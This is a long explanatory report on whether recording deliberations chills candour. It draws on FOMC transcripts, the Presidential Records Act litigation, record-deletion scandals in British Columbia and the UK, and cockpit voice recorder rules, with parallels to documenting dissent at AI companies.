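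But the experts can meet before the recorded meeting. In the version that resembles the Fed, two governors who work in the same city agree on a common position before the third expert, a regional president, arrives. The transcript then shows the governors always agreeing. Because they have already committed themselves, they hold to that position even in cases where the president's view should decide the matter. The committee can end up worse off than with no transcript requirement. If all three experts attend the pre-meeting, the transcript records only the conclusion they reached there.

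Greenspan had warned Congress of "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions". Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, confirmed in a memoir that they took place. Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Later he did this at a gathering of the governors on the Monday before the FOMC met, which Meyer described as "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's prepared speeches. The regional presidents did not take part. This is consistent with the drop in spoken objections, which fell by 71% among governors and much less among presidents.

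Swank and colleagues also considered whether monetary policy had simply become easier to agree on, and found no sign that it had. By one test, the committee departed from the direction it had signalled at the previous meeting eight times in the later period, compared with five times in the earlier one.

This evidence is suggestive, but Meyer arrived more than two years after the change and could not say how often such conversations had happened before it. The theory requires that they became more common or more important, and there are no transcripts of pre-meetings to check. When Hansen and colleagues removed the governors from their analysis, the differences between newcomers and veterans became stronger. Private talks between Greenspan and the governors cannot easily explain a change among presidents who were not invited to them. Perhaps the governors moved some of their arguments into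 private talks, while the newer presidents, who had less opportunity to do that, became more careful in the meetings.

### Secrecy and openness in the laboratory

An experiment can remove the doubts about turnover, editing and the economy, but its participants have much less at stake. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, recruited 132 students in Zurich and put them in groups of three, each with two committee members and an observer. The members had to decide whether a hidden jar was blue or red. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant seeing a ball that always matched the jar. Otherwise they saw a ball that matched it only 55% of the time. The members exchanged signals, chatted online for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it, so blue was the default.

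Members' pay depended entirely on how likely the observer thought they were to be well informed, so they earned nothing for being right. All observers learned the true colour and the group's decision, but what else they could see varied between sessions. The table shows how often the groups got the colour wrong.

| What else the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
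|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Each member's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Each vote and the whole discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The groups made more mistakes overall when the observer could see everything. The effect was clearest when a well-informed member saw red and a poorly informed colleague saw blue. The pair always got it right when the observer saw only the group's decision, because the colleague admitted to knowing little and gave way. When the observer could also watch the discussion, the pair got it wrong 45% of the time. Giving way in public would have revealed that the colleague was poorly informed, so many colleagues stuck to what they had first said.

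The students disagreed openly but refused to change their minds, which is a different failure from conformity. Warsh worried about this refusal when he argued against transcribing the first day of the Bank of England's meetings. A rule that aims only to protect dissenters would not address it.

The middle row of the table shows that when votes were published but discussion stayed private, groups made nearly as many mistakes as they did in full view. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that members would pool their information just as they did in secrecy. A company that kept its debates confidential but published who had voted for a launch might likewise make nearly as many mistakes as one that published both.

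Openness did help when the default was right. Members who stuck to their own signals rarely reached the unanimity needed to choose red, so they seldom chose it wrongly. Someone who thinks a mistaken change is much worse than a missed good one might prefer the open committee. If launching an AI system required everyone's consent, such stubbornness could prevent some bad launches as well as some good ones.

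The experiment probably overstates how much openness would harm a committee like the FOMC. The students had no reason to care about the right answer, and the observer judged them within minutes instead of five years later. They also had no way to become better informed by working harder, so the discipline effect could not appear.

### Less dissent and better advice

Some dissent comes from bias, so a fall in dissent may not be a loss, though researchers often treat it as one. A regional president who always wants higher rates will often disagree with the chair, and the committee may lose little if that person disagrees less. To find out whether publication improved the advice, researchers have to estimate how often members were right.

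*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) attempts this with 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It first confirms that disagreement fell. Before the change, governors' recommendations differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point 29% of the time. Publication cut the disagreement rate by about 10 percentage points for the average governor and by about 4 for the average president. Presidents also moved towards lower interest rates and governors towards higher ones, which brought the two groups closer together.

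The researchers then fit a model to the data. In the model, the economy is either in a recession, when low rates are right, or in a boom, when high rates are right. Each member is either an expert who knows which it is, or someone with imperfect information and a personal leaning who wants outsiders to believe they are an expert. The researchers compare behaviour before and after November 1993 to separate what members wanted from what they did for their reputation, and then calculate how the same people would have behaved under the other rule.

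They find that members gave the right advice more often overall when they expected publication, mainly because they suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. This outweighed the harm from conformity and from some members contradicting what outsiders expected in order to appear well informed. The improvement came in recessions, while in booms members gave better advice when they expected their discussions to stay secret.

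The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a record, but it depends on the model. Nobody can look up the correct interest rate for a meeting in 1985, so a decision counts as right if it fits the state of the economy estimated with the model. The overall gain also assumes that a mistake in a boom matters as much as a mistake in a recession. For AI companies, that is doubtful, because releasing a dangerous system could do far more harm than delaying a safe one. A rule could reduce the total number of errors and still make the most harmful kind more common.

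Not everyone responded in the same way. After publication, regional presidents became more sensitive to unemployment in their own regions. The model predicts more mistakes under the open rule when conditions vary more between regions. People who know they will have readers seem to think about which readers matter most to them, and for a regional president these may include people at home as well as economists.

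Even if less dissent leads to better decisions, it leaves a poorer record. A member who puts aside a personal bias and a member who hides a justified doubt look the same in the transcript, so a reviewer can't tell whether anyone saw a problem coming.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

Psychologists have found a similar mixture of good and bad effects outside central banks. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments on people who must justify their judgements to others, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock conclude that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under certain conditions. Before people form an opinion, they must know that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. It should also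 care more about how people reached their judgement than about how things turned out.

When these conditions fail, people who know what the audience thinks often move towards that view. Those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend the commitment. Being judged on results can also lead them to do this, because someone whose choice is going badly has a motive to prove that it was right.

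FOMC members meet some of the conditions. They know in advance that they will have readers, many of them economists. But Chairman Greenspan spoke first in the policy discussion, so the other members knew his view before they gave their own. Newcomers fell quiet in that discussion but became more adventurous in the discussion of the economy, where they spoke from their own preparation and Greenspan said little. Collecting written views before the decision owner states a preference would make sense, though none of these studies tested that directly.

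Limits on how the records can be used matter here too. Given the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, reviewers may struggle to keep a promise to assess only the reasoning. Members who doubt that promise will keep protecting themselves against blame for a bad outcome.

### From central bankers to employees

The people in these studies had unusually secure jobs. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and regional presidents have renewable five-year terms and boards of their own. None of them worked for Greenspan the way an engineer works for a head of research. They also had little reason to expect that a remark about interest rates or inflation would become evidence against them in court. An employee at a frontier AI developer has to worry about both a manager and a possible lawsuit.

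The career-concerns model suggests that such a person would be more guarded than a central banker, especially if they were new, but not how much more. Newcomers to the FOMC were mostly senior people with established reputations elsewhere, so even the largest effects that Hansen and colleagues found may understate the effect on a junior tester. The evidence within the Fed is also mixed. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects among presidents, who have shorter terms and more bosses to please, but open disagreement fell more among governors, who have more job security and, by Iaryczower and colleagues' estimate, typically care more about their reputations.

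Legal risk is a bigger gap, because it changes who can be hurt by a candid remark. A central banker whose transcript shows a mistake mainly loses some standing. An employee who correctly warns of a danger may hurt the company, since the warning proves that the company knew. Managers would then have a reason to discourage written objections even if nobody worried about looking incompetent, and no model in this literature includes that reason. The same risk could encourage some people to write more. An engineer who expects to be blamed for an accident may want proof of having objected, and a duty to record dissent would provide it.

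The Fed's publication delay is just as hard to transfer to AI companies, because every result from the Fed comes from a single delay of about five years. A long delay would do little to reassure employees whose employer could read the record immediately. FOMC members' independence was their main protection from one another, and a company can't give its staff that independence by changing a release date.

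## Presidential records and government duties to document decisions

White House advisers resemble company employees more than central bankers do, because they work for a decision-maker who can dismiss them. Since 1981, a law has required a record of their deliberations.

Before the 1970s, presidents owned their papers and could do what they liked with them. When Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, he reached an agreement with a government official that would have allowed the destruction of his White House tapes. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) describes how Congress overrode the agreement by statute and took the tapes, along with more than 40 million pages of documents. Nixon sued, and in 1977 the Supreme Court ruled against him. A later court held that the papers had been Nixon's property, so the government had to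 pay for what it had taken, and in 2000 it settled with his estate for $18 million. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 avoids that problem by making the records of later presidents public property from the start.

### What the Act requires

The Act covers documents that the president, the president's immediate staff and the advisory units of the White House create or receive in the course of official duties. The National Archives' *Presidential Records (44 U.S.C. Chapter 22)* gives the United States "complete ownership, possession, and control" of them. Purely private papers, campaign materials with no bearing on official duties, and diaries not used for government business remain private.

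The Presidential Records Act goes further than most record-keeping laws in requiring that records be created. The president must take all necessary steps to ensure that "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are "adequately documented". But the Act doesn't define "adequately", set a deadline for writing a record, list the decisions that need one, or mention dissent. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), Justice Department lawyers who oppose the Act concede that the duty to document leaves the president "considerable discretion".

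The rules for retaining presidential records appear stricter than they are in practice. A sitting president may destroy only records that no longer have administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value, and must first get the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested, the president must send the disposal schedule to congressional committees and wait 60 days, counting only days when Congress is in session. After that, the president may destroy the records even if the Archivist and the committees object, unless Congress passes a law in time to prevent it.

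During the presidency, the president alone controls who sees the records. The Archivist takes custody when the president leaves office, and from then on access depends on who is asking:

| Reader | When the records become available |
|---|---|
| Courts, by subpoena | At once, subject to privilege |
| Congress and its committees, if they need the records and can't get the information elsewhere | At once, subject to privilege |
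| A later president, on the same condition | At once, subject to privilege |
| The public, for most records | After five years, or sooner if archivists finish processing them |
| The public, for confidential advice and some other categories | After up to 12 years, if the outgoing president chooses to restrict them |

The 12-year limit matters most for candour because it covers confidential communications between the president and advisers, or among the advisers. It runs from the end of the presidency, so a memo from the first month of a two-term presidency could stay closed for almost 20 years, and one from the last month for only 12. Agencies can normally withhold their internal deliberations under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, but the Archivist can't use that exemption for presidential records. Once the restriction expires, the fact that a document is deliberative is therefore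 no longer enough to keep it closed. A current or former president can still object by claiming a constitutional privilege, but must do so personally.

Courts and congressional committees that obtain an adviser's memo are not restricted to using it to learn lessons. The long delay in public access protects advisers from journalists and historians, who can do them relatively little harm, but readers with legal powers can ask for the memo as soon as the president leaves office.

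In 2014, Congress barred presidents, vice presidents and their staff from sending official records from private messaging accounts unless they copy in an official account at the time or forward a complete copy within 20 days. Staff who break the rule on purpose can face discipline, but their own supervisors decide whether they violated it. The rule provides no penalty for a president or vice president.

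### Who can enforce it

The courts have mostly declined to supervise presidents' record-keeping. In the last days of the Reagan administration, the journalist Scott Armstrong and others sued to stop the White House from erasing its email backups. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, held that private parties could not use the general law on challenging government agencies to contest a president's compliance with the Presidential Records Act. Later in the same litigation, it made one exception, allowing judges to review White House guidelines on what counts as a presidential record, because otherwise a president could hide an agency's records by relabelling them.

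Disappearing messages exposed another gap. In 2017 the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) sued over reports that White House staff were using apps such as Confide, which deletes a message once the recipient has read it. The White House had already told its staff to preserve official messages, and in 2019 the D.C. Circuit refused to order anything more because it was unwilling to start "micromanaging" the president's daily operations. Such cases are also hard to prove, because the app destroys the evidence that anyone broke the rule.

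The Archivist can do little about missing records. If someone unlawfully removes an agency's records, the Archivist can notify Congress or ask the Attorney General to act. The Presidential Records Act has no equivalent provision, as Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). Prosecutors charged Donald Trump after his first term over documents stored at his Mar-a-Lago resort, but the charges concerned classified material and obstruction of justice. A judge dismissed the case because of how the prosecutor had been appointed.

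For nearly half a century, the Act worked mainly because presidents accepted that it bound them, but in April 2026 the Trump administration stopped accepting this.

### The argument that the Act is unconstitutional

The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch customarily treats as binding, published its opinion on 1 April. It concluded that the Act was entirely invalid and that the president "need not further comply".

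The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that the Constitution gives Congress no power to pass the Presidential Records Act. Congress may demand information that it needs in order to legislate, but the Act collects everything in advance, whether or not Congress is considering legislation. For two centuries Congress negotiated with presidents for their papers, or bought them. The Office considers the 1977 ruling against Nixon wrong, and also distinguishable because it concerned one president's records in a crisis. It also argues that Congress cannot seize presidents' papers, just as it could not seize those of Supreme Court justices.

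The opinion omits the Property Clause, which may be the most important part of the Constitution for this question. The clause lets Congress make rules about property belonging to the United States, and the Act declares presidential records to be such property. Shaub (2026), in *A New Low?*, finds the omission inexplicable because the Justice Department itself relied on the clause when it defended the earlier law against Nixon. Shaub, who once worked in the office that wrote the opinion, criticizes the opinion harshly but grants that the clause doesn't settle what counts as government property. The department's lawyers did address the clause once the dispute reached court.

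Shaub also objects that the opinion treats preserving a document as equivalent to disclosing it. Much of the history in the opinion concerns presidents who refused to give papers to Congress. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the Act gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records, and once the president leaves office, Congress can get them only subject to privilege.

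Most of this reasoning is about the balance between Congress and the presidency and would not apply to a law about companies, but the argument about candour would. The Office of Legal Counsel believes the Act may discourage advisers from giving unpopular advice, because they can't know whether anyone will claim privilege for it years later. Claiming privilege is politically damaging. The next president may refuse to support a predecessor's claim, and once a former president dies, only the incumbent can make one.

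This explains well why people might not trust a promise of confidentiality that someone else has to keep. The evidence for an actual chilling effect is much weaker. The office relies mainly on its own earlier opinions about forcing advisers to testify before Congress, which it admits are not a perfect analogy. Its discussion of candour includes no example of an adviser who held back because of the Act. The research on the Federal Reserve suggests that the worry is reasonable, but a White House adviser faces a longer and less certain wait before disclosure than the Fed's five years, which could make the effect weaker or harder to predict.

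Former officials stress that presidents need their predecessors' records. John Bellinger, a legal adviser to the National Security Council under George W. Bush, told Carrie Johnson in NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that a written document is often the only record of what a foreign leader said to a president. Bush's staff sometimes asked for President Clinton's papers for this reason. Most White House staff leave with their president, so new staff have to learn from the files what long-serving colleagues could tell them in an agency.

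### The lawsuits and the injunction

The day after the opinion, White House Counsel David Warrington sent staff new guidance. He told them to keep preserving material related to their duties, to use official email and not to delete emails permanently. He said they should keep a text message only if it was "the sole record" of a decision or action or held unique information, and he encouraged them to copy any such information into an email or memo.

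On 6 April the American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and CREW filed a second suit later that month. Judge Bates heard the cases together on 13 May and a week later issued a preliminary decision about which side was likely to win.

He found that the guidance fell short of the Act in three ways. First, its rule on texts was circular. A text stopped being unique once somebody had copied its unique information into a memo, so almost no texts would survive. The White House archived texts from work phones anyway, according to its head of information technology, but had no provision for personal phones. Second, the guidance didn't cover records that the president or vice president created themselves. Third, the government's lawyer could not say whether the president would notify the Archivist before destroying anything.

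A memo summarizing a text message is a poor substitute for the message itself if a reviewer wants to know who objected, because whoever writes the memo chooses what to include and may do so after the argument is settled.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also had to explain why these plaintiffs could sue when earlier ones could not. The government argued that the Act barred this kind of review. Judge Bates answered that officials who considered the Act void could not be acting under it, so the plaintiffs could probably challenge them directly under the Constitution. A White House that ignored the Act while claiming to respect it might have been harder to sue. He also held that the plaintiffs' injury was current, even though they could not request most of these records for about eight years, because a record deleted in 2026 would no longer exist to be requested in 2034.

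He held that Congress probably had the power to pass the Act under the Property Clause, and also under its power to make laws that help the government carry out its functions. He was not persuaded that compliance was a heavy burden, because Presidents had complied for almost 50 years, including Trump in his first term, and the new guidance voluntarily imposed much the same work.

The injunction took effect on 26 May. It covers the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* reports that it does not bind Trump or Vice President Vance. Courts generally can't order a president to carry out official duties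 in a particular way, but an aide who receives a message from the president has to keep it.

In its appeal, the administration argued only that the whole Act is unconstitutional. In American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026), the plaintiffs reply that to win, the government must show either that the Act is invalid in every application or that the rest of it can't survive without an invalid part. Congress included a clause in the Act that keeps the other provisions in force if one is held invalid.

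Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 16 October. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*, they "hounded" the government's lawyer as they looked for a limit on a president's authority over official papers. They appear not to have ruled by early December. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who sympathises with the challenge, told NPR that the administration wants the case to reach the Supreme Court. But he thought Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law. He objected to the provisions on congressional access and to the presumption that the public will eventually see the records. The two sides may disagree less about whether to keep records than their briefs suggest.

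### British Columbia after the deleted emails

In November 2014 someone asked British Columbia's transport ministry for records about Highway 16, a northern road along which many women, most of them Indigenous, had disappeared or been murdered. The ministry replied that it had none. The following May a former ministry employee, Tim Duncan, wrote to the province's information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham. He said he had found relevant emails, and that when he hesitated to delete them, a ministerial aide took his keyboard and deleted them.

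Denham investigated, and her October 2015 report, *Access Denied*, made "triple deleting" famous in Canada. A user moved an email to the deleted items folder, deleted it from there, and then purged it from the folder that allowed recovery. Doing this before the nightly or monthly backup could remove the email for good. Denham also found that a senior aide in the premier's office routinely deleted her own sent emails. George Gretes, the ministerial aide from Duncan's account, later pleaded guilty to misleading the commissioner and paid a $2,500 fine. Deleting records to evade a request became an offence in the province only in 2021.

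Denham had warned in 2013 that officials were conducting business orally and leaving no records for anyone to request. A ban on deletion can't fix that, so she recommended a legal duty to document as well. The legislature passed one in 2017, which took effect in 2019. The head of each government body must have an appropriate system for creating and keeping adequate records of its decisions, and the government's chief records officer can issue directives on what "adequate" means.

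This is more workable than the American wording, because a government official can define and revise the standard. But the law only requires ministries to have a system, so a ministry with good templates and training could comply even if its minister settled a question by phone and left no record. The law also left enforcement inside the government, although Denham had asked for independent oversight.

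That weakness showed almost immediately, in 2019, when opposition politicians accused Jinny Sims, the minister responsible for the new law, of using private email and messaging for government business. Denham's successor, Michael McEvoy, objected that the law made the minister primarily responsible for her own ministry's compliance. There is little published evidence on whether officials in the province now write down more of their reasons.

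### The missing messages in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry

By 2020 much of the argument inside the British government took place on WhatsApp. Britain has no general statutory duty to document decisions, so Heather Hallett's public inquiry into the pandemic depended heavily on what people happened to have kept.

Hallett first had difficulty getting access to records. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, held messages and notebooks from Boris Johnson's time in office and wanted to remove what it considered irrelevant before handing them over. It took the inquiry to court and lost in July 2023. The High Court left it to Hallett to decide what was relevant, so the Cabinet Office could not filter the material first.

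Around 5,000 of Johnson's messages were missing from his old phone, and no court could recover them. They dated from the end of January to June 2020, a period that includes the decision to impose the first national lockdown. Technical evidence pointed to a possible factory reset, but Johnson told the inquiry that he didn't remember one and had not deleted anything. Rishi Sunak, who had been finance minister, said that he had changed phones several times and no longer had his messages. Both losses could have happened without bad faith, since a record that exists only on a politician's phone can be lost through carelessness.

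In Scotland, deletion was more deliberate. Nicola Sturgeon, then head of the Scottish Government, acknowledged that she had not kept her messages but said that anything important had gone into the official record. Under government policy, staff were told to copy the main points of a discussion into that record and delete the messages. Warrington's guidance later encouraged a similar practice for texts in Washington. In one surviving group chat, senior civil servant Ken Thomson reminded colleagues that freedom-of-information requests could cover their messages and that they should know where to find the button for clearing the chat. The Scottish Government has since decided to stop using WhatsApp for official business.

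Some of the inquiry's most candid evidence came from the private notes of Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, which no recording duty would have produced. He wrote them in the evenings to unwind and said he had never meant anyone to read them. They recorded his frustration with ministers on the day he felt it. Under the American Act, notes like these would probably count as a personal diary, which he could have taken home.

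### Did freedom of information make officials write less?

Since January 2005, Britain's Freedom of Information Act has given the public a right to request government records. Tony Blair, whose government passed the act, later called himself a fool for doing so and argued that people weighing a difficult decision would be careful about what they put in writing. Several former heads of the civil service agreed with him.

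Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover tested this claim in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), mainly by interviewing officials. They found little evidence that the Act had made people write less down, apart from some politically sensitive cases. Many officials worried more about having no record if they later had to account for a decision. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act in 2012 heard strong warnings about a chilling effect, including from Gus O'Donnell, the recently retired head of the civil service, but could not conclude with any certainty that the effect existed.

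Interviews are a weak way to find out whether officials have stopped writing frank memos. An official who has stopped may not want to admit it, or may not have noticed, and researchers can't request a memo that nobody wrote. Unlike the Fed's members, who were taped throughout, British officials could choose not to write anything down.

Records can also be thin for reasons unrelated to disclosure. In July 2004 Robin Butler's official review of intelligence on Iraq criticised the informality of Blair's government, in which small groups of ministers and advisers discussed the war without the papers that would normally have supported a cabinet decision. The public's right to request records began six months later. A comparison of files from 2003 and 2006 would have to separate the effects of the Act from those of email and of Blair's dislike of formal meetings.

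The British evidence suggests that any effect on formal records was small in the Act's early years. It is a less reliable guide to current practice, because Hazell and his colleagues finished their interviews before WhatsApp was in common use in government, and Thomson's reminder about clearing the chat referred directly to freedom of information.

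## Cockpit voice recorders and limits on how a recording may be used

A microphone in the cockpit picks up whatever an airline crew say. Pilots therefore cannot avoid leaving a record the way an official who fears disclosure can, by settling a question by phone and writing nothing down. Pilots have tolerated the device since the 1960s, partly because the law restricts how the recordings may be used.

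### A loop that erases itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the cockpit voice recorder in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The microphone usually sits on the overhead panel between the two pilots. It captures their conversation, their exchanges with cabin crew and air traffic control, and sounds such as engine noise and stall warnings. From the recording, investigators can work out how fast an engine was turning or when a system failed. They can also judge whether the crew followed procedure, how tired the crew were and what the crew thought was happening.

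A cockpit voice recorder runs while the aircraft has power, and once its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last part of the flight. After a lesser event the power stays on, so somebody has to switch the recorder off before it records over the event, and this may depend on the people the recording could embarrass. A recording is therefore more likely to survive a disaster than a near miss.

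In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco lined up with a parallel taxiway instead. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before it began to climb. By the time Air Canada's managers learned how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents in the United States, still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the crew made their decisions or what they believed they were seeing.

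A cockpit recording was also lost in January 2024, after a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. The crew landed safely, but the recorder kept running and overwrote the audio. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that this loss prompted the FAA to issue a safety alert in July 2026 on how to preserve recordings.

### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

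The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes of audio. A 2008 rule raised the American minimum to two hours. In October 2018 the NTSB asked for 25 hours, listing 14 events since 2003 in which the recorder had overwritten audio that investigators needed. By January 2024 the agency had counted at least 14 more.

Other regulators had already moved. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for commercial aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021. The European Union has a similar rule. The US Congress followed in 2024, and the FAA published its own rule in February 2026. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026) fixed typographical and formatting errors that May. An August 2026 notice to operators, *Requirements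 for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, sets out the resulting dates:

| Aircraft | When they need a 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 | From the start |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |
| Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft that already need a recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |

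Congress itself set the deadline for existing airliners, and it applies without any further rule. The FAA found that equipping a new aircraft with a 25-hour recorder instead of a two-hour one adds at most about $5,200. But replacing the recorders in the roughly 23,000 aircraft that already have them would cost about $580 million in equipment alone, which is one reason the FAA's own rule covers only new aircraft.

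### What the pilots objected to

The FAA received 114 comments on its proposal, 37 of which raised privacy. Several pilots' unions feared that recordings would leak. The Teamsters warned that employers might misunderstand what they heard, so crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents. The Independent Pilots Association said other countries were using recordings to treat accidents as crimes. A few people pointed out that a 25-hour recorder would also capture earlier flights that had nothing to do with the accident.

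Older recorders protected privacy by accident, because they recorded over most conversations before anyone could ask for them. If recorders keep 25 hours of conversation, possibly including that of other crews, rules on access and use have to protect privacy instead.

The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it from using a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that nobody had ever reported it for misusing one. But the recorder goes back to its owner or operator once an investigation ends, and the FAA says it has no authority over what an airline then does with it. The agency told the pilots to raise that concern with the airlines.

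So the regulator's limit on use does not apply to employers, though many pilots have most reason to fear their employer listening. Under European rules, an airline needs the consent of the crew members concerned and may use a recording only to maintain or improve safety. American pilots have to rely largely on what their unions can negotiate. In its reply to the unions, the FAA offered no measurements of whether longer recordings would make crews talk less. It judged that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns.

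### What investigators may publish

The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. Under the annex, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Under standard 5.12, a country may release a cockpit recording for any other purpose only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. Each country writes its own version of these rules into law.

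In the United States, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars the NTSB from releasing any part of a cockpit recording. The NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at the public hearing or, if there isn't one, when it publishes most of its other factual reports. It may not release the rest of the transcript. It can refer to the recording in safety recommendations at any time. It may also describe a recording early on, and ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026) reported plans for a readout soon after an Amazon cargo plane overran a runway in September. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), employees who release anything prematurely or without authority can be disciplined.

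The Fed protects its members mainly by delaying publication. Under these rules, the NTSB publishes much sooner, often while the investigation is still open, but leaves out whatever has no bearing on the accident. The NTSB is well placed to decide what is relevant because it neither employs nor punishes the pilots.

WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to the crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 in 1988. Shortly before take-off, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits so that it would be on the recorder "in case we crash". The plane crashed moments later because they had not set the wing flaps properly. The audio was released, which humiliated the pilots and the airline, and Congress acted. But the notes to the U.S. Code show that Congress first added a provision on these recordings in 1982 and restated it in 1990, so the crash probably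 led to a stricter rule rather than the first one. The joke also suggests that this crew remembered the recorder and were hardly inhibited by it, though one crew is very weak evidence.

In May 2026 it turned out that the NTSB had unknowingly been publishing cockpit sound. A UPS cargo plane had crashed in Louisville the previous November, killing 15 people, and investigators wanted to identify a ringing noise on the recording. They posted spectrograms, images that plot the frequencies in a sound over time. An engineer, Scott Manley, wrote online that people could probably turn the images back into audio. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not share his result, but others posted theirs.

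In a notice called *Docket Status*, the NTSB acknowledged the reconstructions and temporarily closed its whole system of public case files. By the end of May it had restored most of the files, but 41 were still under review. The ban in Title 49 applies to the NTSB itself, so the agency's chair could only urge social media companies to remove the clips. A custodian who promises confidentiality for decades is also guessing what future software will be able to recover from the parts already released.

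### What a court may hear

American courts can obtain a recording, but only through a procedure that another part of the U.S. Code lays down:

1. By default, a party to a case cannot use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, to get the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript.
2. A judge who is considering an exception first listens to the recording in private. Only if there is no recording available may the judge turn to the unpublished transcript.
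3. The judge must find that the published transcript does not give the party enough information for a fair trial, and that the party needs the recording to fill the gap.
4. The judge must then restrict the recording to that case and forbid anyone to pass it to people who don't need it there. If it becomes evidence, the court must seal it.

In addition, nobody suing for damages may use any part of the NTSB's report on the accident as evidence.

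The procedure also applies in criminal cases. At the trial of Zacarias Moussaoui over the attacks of 11 September 2001, prosecutors planned to play the jury the recording from United Flight 93. In the *Government's Motion for Protective Order Regarding Cockpit Voice Recorders*, they asked the judge for the restrictions that the statute requires. The law therefore limits how widely a recording is disclosed, but it doesn't guarantee pilots that prosecutors will never hear it.

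### The Halifax recording

A Canadian case shows how judges apply such a test when the parties disagree. In March 2015 an Air Canada flight from Toronto, with 138 people on board, landed short of the runway at Halifax in wind and snow. Twenty-five people went to hospital. Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, the airport, the manufacturer Airbus and others. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada had investigated the accident and published a report that did not assign blame. It held the only copy of the cockpit recording.

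Airbus asked for the recording, arguing that the pilots' pre-trial testimony had left gaps about what happened on landing that only the recording could fill. The Board, Air Canada and the pilots objected. One defendant could use a remark in the cockpit to shift blame to another, so the people recorded faced a risk from other defendants as well as from the passengers' lawyers.

Canadian law protects these recordings in "legal, disciplinary, or other proceedings" (statute quoted in Canadian Lawyer, *In ruling on disclosure of airplane cockpit voice recordings*). A court or coroner can lift the protection if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs it. In the case the article covers, the first judge listened to the recording in private and ordered its release under "very stringent conditions". Only the parties and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers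 could have it, according to the Commercial Litigation Blog.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022). Justice Nicholas Kasirer explained that secrecy is the default and that whoever wants the recording must justify an exception. A judge weighs the pilots' privacy and the value to safety of free conversation in the cockpit against how relevant the recording is, how much it would prove, and whether the same evidence exists elsewhere. Reliability and usefulness alone don't justify an exception, because recordings nearly always have both. The judge should first consider other ways of filling gaps in the evidence, such as letting the pilots refresh their memories from the Board's report. In this case, the gaps concerned what had caused the accident, and therefore who was liable.

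The two dissenting judges largely accepted that test but thought the first judge had misapplied it. They said he had ordered release partly because the recording would make the evidence complete, and had wrongly given weight to the power of class actions to change companies' behaviour. Since nobody on the Supreme Court had heard the recording, they wanted a different judge to reconsider whether to release it.

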